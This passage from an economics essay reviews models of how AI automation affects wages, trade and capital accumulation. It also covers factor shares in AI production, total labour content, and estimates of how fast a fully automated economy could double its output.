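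Susskind assumes that AI keeps improving at a constant rate. The cut-off then moves towards the most complex task, and the wage eventually falls as fast as AI improves. That rate is 5 per cent a period in Susskind's simulation. Susskind notes that the simulation does not work for every choice of parameters. If AI stopped improving, accumulation would also stop, and people would keep some of the tasks. Hoon's additive robots never improve, so the wage in that economy has a floor.

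Traditional capital makes workers more productive. In the example, 45 per cent more of it would bring the wage back to 100, but Susskind holds the stock constant. Even if investors could add to it, wages would not recover while AI kept improving, because they would want as high a return on traditional capital as on AI.

Economists such as David Autor argue that automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. Susskind accepts this but doubts that people will keep the remaining tasks, since economists have often underestimated what machines can do. In 2003, for example, Autor and two colleagues judged that firms could not readily automate driving, and an early driverless car appeared two years later.

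Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a different reason for optimism. When machines displace people, labour becomes less scarce, which gives firms a reason to invent new tasks that people do best. Susskind replies that the same argument should have applied to horses, but when engines replaced horses, no surge of new tasks for them followed. His example shows that cheap labour alone does not guarantee new work, but people could still keep their advantage in the new tasks that do appear.

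Even while the set of human tasks shrinks, wages can rise for a time. Korinek and Suh derive a formula for this in a model where tasks have an elasticity of substitution σ:

wage growth = (output growth − rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks)/σ

With σ at 0.5 and output growing by 3 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year if the human share shrinks by 2 per cent a year, but fall by 2 per cent a year if it shrinks by 4 per cent. If capital accumulates too slowly compared with automation, people eventually have to compete directly with machines, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital produces. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates an economy without capital accumulation in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise at first because capital becomes more productive, but the loss of tasks eventually cancels the whole gain.

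### When AI helps to make AI

Workers can also move into AI production instead of out of it. This happens in the basic model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, where AI works only in the consumption sector. The model has three kinds of workers:

- replaceable workers, whose work AI can do in the consumption sector but not in AI production
- AI builders, such as software architects, whom AI cannot replace and who can work in either sector
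- other workers, such as nurses, who work only in the consumption sector and whom AI cannot replace.

Suppose the three groups are equally large and equally important in the consumption sector, and the AI-producing sector spends half its budget on replaceable workers and half on builders. Let A be the AI-producing sector's productivity. AI becomes worth producing when A reaches 2. When A is 3, about 63 per cent of replaceable workers have moved into AI production, and at 3.46 all of them have.

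Until then, replaceable workers earn exactly the price of AI, because employers in the consumption sector can use either. Competition keeps that price equal to the cost of producing AI, which depends on the wages of both replaceable workers and builders. Together, these conditions give

builders' wage / replaceable workers' wage = (A/2)²

This formula does not include the size of the AI-producing sector or the number of workers of each kind. If some replaceable workers retrained as builders, they would earn more, but the wage gap would stay the same. Builders' wages would fall, and the price of AI would fall too, which would lower the wages of the remaining replaceable workers.

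Each group's share of total output can be calculated from the size of the sector. If spending on AI is a fraction E of output, replaceable workers receive 1/3 − E/2 and builders receive 1/3 + E/2. When A is 3, E is 26 per cent, so replaceable workers receive about 21 per cent of output and builders about 46 per cent.

In the basic model, substitution ends once all replaceable workers have left the consumption sector, because AI cannot follow them into AI production. The wage gap then stays at three to one, and further improvements in AI raise everyone's wages. An extended version lets AI do replaceable workers' jobs in AI production as well. The model's equations give these results:

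| | A = 2 | A = 3.46 | A = 10, AI not used to make AI | A = 10, AI used to make AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 157 | 189 |
| Replaceable workers' wage | 100 | 55 | 78 | 15 |
| Builders' wage | 100 | 165 | 235 | 364 |
| Other workers' wage | 100 | 110 | 157 | 189 |

When both sectors use AI, replaceable workers compete with it in either one. They earn the price of AI in both, so the model does not determine where they work. As A rises, that price keeps falling relative to builders' wages, and firms keep adding AI to the work replaceable workers still do. Substitution therefore has no finite end point, and the wage gap grows without limit.

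This requires productivity in AI production to keep rising. If it stayed constant, the fixed number of builders would limit AI production, as any task that only humans can do would.

### Accumulating capital at world prices

People in a closed economy have to produce everything they use. A small country that trades can sell surplus bread abroad without lowering its price, so no price change offsets the Rybczynski effect. The original bakery economy produces 40 loaves and 40 new machines when it has 120 machines, 80 loaves and 20 new machines when it has 180, and 120 loaves and no new machines when it has 240.

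If the two sectors swap input mixes, the same capital accumulation eliminates the bakeries instead. So a trading country that accumulates capital moves towards AI production if the AI-producing sector is the capital-intensive one, and away from it otherwise.

The extra capital does not raise wages until the country has specialised, and then only if it helps workers instead of replacing them.

A country that has stopped building machines can still accumulate them by importing them. If a machine costs one loaf and δ is 0.1, the economy with 240 machines has to export 24 of its 120 loaves a year to replace those that wear out. Any further exports can pay for additional machines, but somebody has to save for them out of wages or capital income.

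Trade changes the condition for growth without limit. One more machine in a bakery raises output by f_C'(k_C) loaves, each of which buys 1/p machines abroad. For a country that imports all its machines, sustained accumulation therefore requires

f_C'(k_C)/p > δ + ρ

however large k_C becomes. The consumption sector's technology, which has no bearing on this in a closed economy, here takes the place of the missing investment sector. In the Cobb-Douglas bakery economy, with ρ at 0.02 and p constant, accumulation stops at about 43 machines per worker.

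Accumulation can continue if p keeps falling. A small country could import machines from the earlier economy where machines make machines without labour, at a price that falls by 6.5 per cent a year. If it had the same baking technology and preferences as that economy, its capital, consumption and wages would grow as fast as they do there, and it would exchange about 26 per cent of its bread for machines. Its growth would depend on the AI-producing sector abroad, but it would never need one of its own.

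### Where robots are most productive

Investors can also place robots directly in other countries. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) studies two countries that produce the same good with people, robots or both. Robots can move between the countries, but people cannot. As a country gets more robots, they take over more tasks, so the output added by each extra robot falls only to a certain minimum.

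Suppose the minimum annual return on a robot is 25 per cent of its cost in one country and 20 per cent in the other. With δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and η = 1, consumption could eventually grow by 13 per cent a year in the first country and 8 per cent in the second if each were closed. If they share a capital market, investors from both can always earn at least 25 per cent on robots in the first country. They stop adding robots in the second before the return there falls below 25 per cent, so its production stops growing. This happens even if the gap in robot productivity is tiny.

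Momoda and colleagues find that people in the second country are nevertheless better off with open capital markets. They can own robots abroad, and their consumption grows by 13 per cent a year instead of 8. This result assumes that a typical household owns such assets. The model's equations also imply an upper limit on wages in both countries, so people who live only on wages eventually stop sharing in the growth.

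In other trade models, workers in poorer countries fare better. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers conclude that wages and welfare in poorer countries may rise when rich countries adopt robots.

Momoda and colleagues compare their theory with data on 62 countries from 1994 to 2019. They relate each country's GDP growth to growth in its industrial robots, other capital and employment. Their regression controls for fixed differences between countries and shocks common to all countries in a given year. It also lets the effect of robots differ in countries that ranked in the top ten for robots per manufacturing worker at least once between 2000 and 2019.

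In those countries, each additional percentage point of robot growth is associated with an additional 0.01 percentage points of GDP growth. In the others, the regression shows no clear relationship. Robot stocks in the leading group grew by 124 per cent from 2010 to 2019, which corresponds to only about 1.24 per cent more GDP over the decade.

The result holds with other measures of labour and when the leading group is the top five countries. It disappears when the group includes the top fifteen, or when Momoda and colleagues drop the 10% of observations with the fastest robot growth. Causation could also run the other way, since fast-growing economies can afford more robots. The regression does not track movements of robots or investment between countries, so it does not test the model's main prediction.

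## How much labour and capital AI production uses

What the two-sector models predict about AI depends on how much labour and capital the investment sector uses. Economists can estimate this from national accounts and company filings, usually by measuring labour's share of a sector's income. If both sectors pay the same wage and the same rental, these shares convert directly into factor intensity:

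k = ω × capital's share / labour's share

If a sector pays 70 per cent of its income to labour, its k is 0.43ω. If it pays 66 per cent, its k is 0.52ω, which is about 20 per cent more capital per worker.

### Factor shares in the national accounts

Valentinyi and Herrendorf (2008), in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level*, estimated the shares of income going to capital and labour in sectors of the US economy. Capital's share in agriculture is more than twice its share in construction and over 50 per cent larger than its share in the whole economy, so construction is much less capital-intensive than average. Construction has a large effect on the investment sector, because buildings and other structures make up about half the value of the capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 model of an automated US economy.

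Suppose capital's share of income is a third in the economy as a whole and in equipment-making, but only a quarter in construction. If structures are half of all investment, capital's share in the investment sector is 29 per cent. The consumption sector is then slightly more capital-intensive than the investment sector, which guarantees stability in Uzawa's model.

AI production seems to use more capital per worker than the economy as a whole. National accounts have no separate AI sector, so Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use information and communication technology as a stand-in. In 2020, labour's share in that sector was between 1.8 and 8.3 percentage points below its share in the whole economy across the United States, the EU-15 and China. Their climate-economy model sets labour's share at 66 per cent in AI production and 70 per cent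 overall. If the overall share is 70 per cent everywhere, the measured gaps imply that the AI-producing sector uses between 9 and 45 per cent more capital per worker than average.

The difference appears smaller in their figures for quantities of capital and labour. They put AI capital in 2020 at $0.95 trillion out of a world total of $295 trillion, or 0.32 per cent, and AI workers at 0.3 per cent of the workforce. On these figures, capital per worker in AI is only about 7 per cent above average. However, the estimate of AI capital starts from investment in private AI companies, which spend some of it on wages. Ye and colleagues multiply that sum by 1.9 to allow for government funding and spending by listed companies.

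Information technology is also a rough stand-in for AI production. It includes phone networks and software consulting as well as data centres, and the 2020 data predate most of the recent spending on AI. Ye and colleagues also count only employees' pay as labour income. If self-employment is less common in information technology than elsewhere, the true gap in labour's share is larger than measured.

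### What AI research and AI companies spend

Evidence from AI research itself points to a much larger difference. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected 151 deep-learning models for two computer-vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated how a model's performance depended on computing power and on its authors' skill, which they inferred from publication records. A competitive firm with the estimated technology would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering, where capital typically accounts for 3 to 20 per cent of spending.

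Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that research of this kind could nearly double productivity growth if it spread across the economy. Their growth model has the long-run result

growth rate of ideas = n(β + γ)/(1 − β − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the workforce. The other symbols give the percentage rise in the output of new ideas from 1 per cent more research capital (β), research labour (γ) or existing ideas (φ). With γ at 0.4 and φ at 0.5, raising capital's share of research spending from 6 to 30 per cent raises the growth of ideas from 0.9n to 1.7n. But if the workforce is constant, n is zero and so is long-run growth, however capital-intensive research becomes. This is the same limit that fixed labour placed on machines.

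Company accounts also show high spending on computing. Epoch AI, a research group, broke down the costs of three AI companies. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026, and those for Anthropic come from press reports.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
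|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | included above | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Operating expenses were therefore about $17 billion, of which computing and infrastructure made up 53 per cent. For the third quarter, figures from the investment-research site Sacra imply a share of about 56 per cent, or 64 per cent if expenses exclude some $2 billion that Anthropic set aside to match donations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed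 to roughly $800 billion of future spending on computing. At the third quarter's rate, that would last about twenty years.

### Why these shares mislead

Part of an AI company's computing bill pays for labour. The money often goes to a cloud provider, which employs people and buys electricity and chips from other firms that do too. If 40 per cent of Z.ai's spending on computing and 70 per cent of its other non-staff costs ended up as wages in the supply chain, labour would receive about 58 per cent of the company's total costs, compared with the 23 per cent that goes to its own staff.

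The accounts also combine the cost of improving AI with the cost of producing more of it. Research and training improve the model, while running another copy of an existing model takes chips and electricity but hardly any work by the people who designed it. If the quantity of AI grows while technology stays constant, most of the relevant labour is therefore in chip plants, power stations, mines and construction.

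### Total labour content

The total labour content of a product is the labour that its makers use directly plus the labour that went into everything they use up. The example below calculates it for a small economy with two industries, and the figures include the wear on machines and AI during production.

| | Years of work | Machines used up | AI used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
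| One machine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Let v_M be the total labour content of a unit of AI and v_K that of a machine. Then

v_M = 0.1 + 0.4v_K

v_K = 0.7 + 0.2v_K + 0.2v_M

and the solution is v_M = 0.5 and v_K = 1. Only a fifth of the labour in a unit of AI comes from the AI-producing sector. The rest comes from making the machines.

With 100 workers, this economy can produce at most 200 units of AI a year on top of what production uses up. The table shows how automation would change this maximum.

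| | Labour content of a unit of AI | Most AI that 100 workers can produce a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original methods | 0.50 | 200 |
| No labour in the AI-producing sector | 0.39 | 257 |
| Half as much labour in machine-building | 0.31 | 327 |

Halving the labour in machine-building has a larger effect than removing every job in the AI-producing sector. Neither change makes growth unlimited, because each unit of AI still requires a fixed amount of human work. Removing labour from both industries would make growth unlimited. Building a machine would then use up 0.2 of a machine directly and 0.08 through the AI it needs, so the two industries could reproduce themselves without people.

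The same method works for any number of industries. If the list l gives each industry's direct labour and the table A gives the inputs it uses up, then total labour content is v = l(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Even a single human task far up the supply chain keeps total labour content above zero, as long as firms cannot replace it.

### How fast a fully automated economy could double

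If total labour content fell to zero, the speed of growth would depend on how much capital is needed for production. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated US economy with existing production methods could double its output roughly every year. He explains the calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose second part is the source of the 71-sector figures given earlier.

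With a single industry, the calculation takes one line. Suppose a dollar's worth of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of capital and requires 80 cents of capital to be in place. The remaining 40 cents can go into new capital, so the fastest possible growth rate is

0.40/0.80 = 0.5 a year

and output doubles in 1.4 years. Binder replaces these three numbers with tables for 398 industries and looks for the mix of outputs at which all of them can grow at the same rate. This is the kind of balanced mix that the economies with machines and AI had, and economists call its growth rate the von Neumann growth rate. The data on materials come from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Other official statistics supply the capital stocks and depreciation rates.

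Binder then adds the cost of replacing people. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees, because it runs around the clock. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of about 130. The table shows how the estimate falls as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds further costs. "Emergency" means factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

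| Growth rate a year (doubling time in years) | Current working hours | Emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) |
| With more expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) |
| With delays in building and delivery | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) |
| With part of output going to consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) |

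The last row assumes that people choose their saving as in the growth models above. Its figures fit an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 10 per cent a year. This ρ is high, but it might describe people who fear that a disaster will destroy their investments.

Results are similar for other rich countries. If labour costs nothing and the economy is divided more coarsely, into 45 industries, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Binder leaves out the United Kingdom because of a problem with its capital data, and Ireland because multinational companies shift profits there, which inflates measured output relative to the capital actually in the country.

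An economy growing this fast would produce a very different mix of goods. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robot-making would account for 1.4 per cent and data centres for only 0.5 per cent. The most important jobs to automate are therefore on building sites and in machine shops. Labour's share in construction is high today.

Moving to this mix takes time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities take 4.3 years to double at current working hours, then 1.9 years to double again.

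### Weak points of the estimate

The cost of AI labour is very uncertain. The figure of 130 employees per server relies on a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In Binder's results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth at current working hours from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, though he writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. A tenfold rise covers only part of Carlsmith's range.

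Official statistics report capital for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder assigns each of the 398 industries its group's ratio of capital to output. This could hide a bottleneck in a specialised industry. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced chip-making as a possible bottleneck, because it relies on complex equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that an economy can make up for long delivery times by expanding the industry, but added that he had not investigated the question in detail.

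The model also counts only equipment and structures, including public roads and water systems, as capital. It leaves out land and stocks of unfinished goods. If firms needed more of these as output rose, growth would slow.

Energy could slow growth more than metals would. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. At emergency hours, replacing fossil fuels entirely with nuclear power would lower growth from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, while replacing them with solar power and four hours of battery storage would lower it to 0.45. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

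Above all, the estimate assumes that machines can do every task in the supply chain. Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that machines cannot do to hold back output for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move into the remaining tasks. But workers can move only into tasks they are able to do. If the last human job were maintaining chip-making equipment, for example, most former drivers and accountants could not take it up quickly.

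Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Today's factories are set up for human workers paid human wages, and their owners would choose different methods if labour were cheap and capital scarce. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for such changes and puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

### Is labour leaving AI development?

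AI companies report that their own research needs less human work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its AI agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is consistent with Besiroglu and colleagues'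 finding that AI research is capital-intensive.

These figures cover research but not physical production. In the two-industry example, removing all labour from the AI-producing sector lowered the total labour content of AI by only 22 per cent. Automated research could have a larger effect indirectly if it led to robots that can build chip plants and power stations.

### How long chips and models last

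Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened this period from six years to five for some of its servers because AI was speeding up technical change, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years. With a five-year period, a company writes off 20 per cent of the cost each year. Ye and colleagues assume that AI capital depreciates at half that rate, 10 per cent a year.

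A chip's economic life depends on what its services are worth. In Binder's figures, a server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000 and earn about $140,000 a year in rent, and electricity costs 3.8 per cent of that rent. If electricity is the only cost the owner can avoid by switching the server off, the server is worth running until the rent has fallen by about 96 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the rent | Years until the rent no longer covers electricity | Total rent by then |
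|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 15 | about $670,000 |
| 40% | between 6 and 7 | about $340,000 |

In the second case, the server stays in use beyond its accounting life but never earns back its cost. Investors who expected this would not buy the server at that price, even though it works.

Trained models lose value much faster than chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving in a little over three months. If the price of equivalent AI falls at that rate and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the user cost formula gives 0.97c for a model that never wears out, close to the 1.05c for Samuelson's one-period robot. However, Epoch AI measured the cost of using AI, not of training it, so the figure is only an indirect guide to what a trained model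 is worth.

Chips become obsolete more slowly than the cost of AI falls, because part of that fall comes from better software, which existing chips can often run. A new model can therefore make an old model worthless while increasing the useful work that the same chips do.

The self-replication condition should count only wear as depreciation, not obsolescence. *The AI Industrial Explosion* holds technology constant but uses official depreciation rates, which include a lot of obsolescence, and this biases its growth estimates downward. However, machines that run day and night may wear out faster. If depreciation rose in proportion to output, growth at emergency hours would be about 2.5 percentage points lower.

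Chip lifetime hardly affects Binder's estimate, because data centres are such a small part of the fastest-growing economy. Chip lifetime would matter much more if AI needed far more computing power to replace a worker than Carlsmith's central figure.
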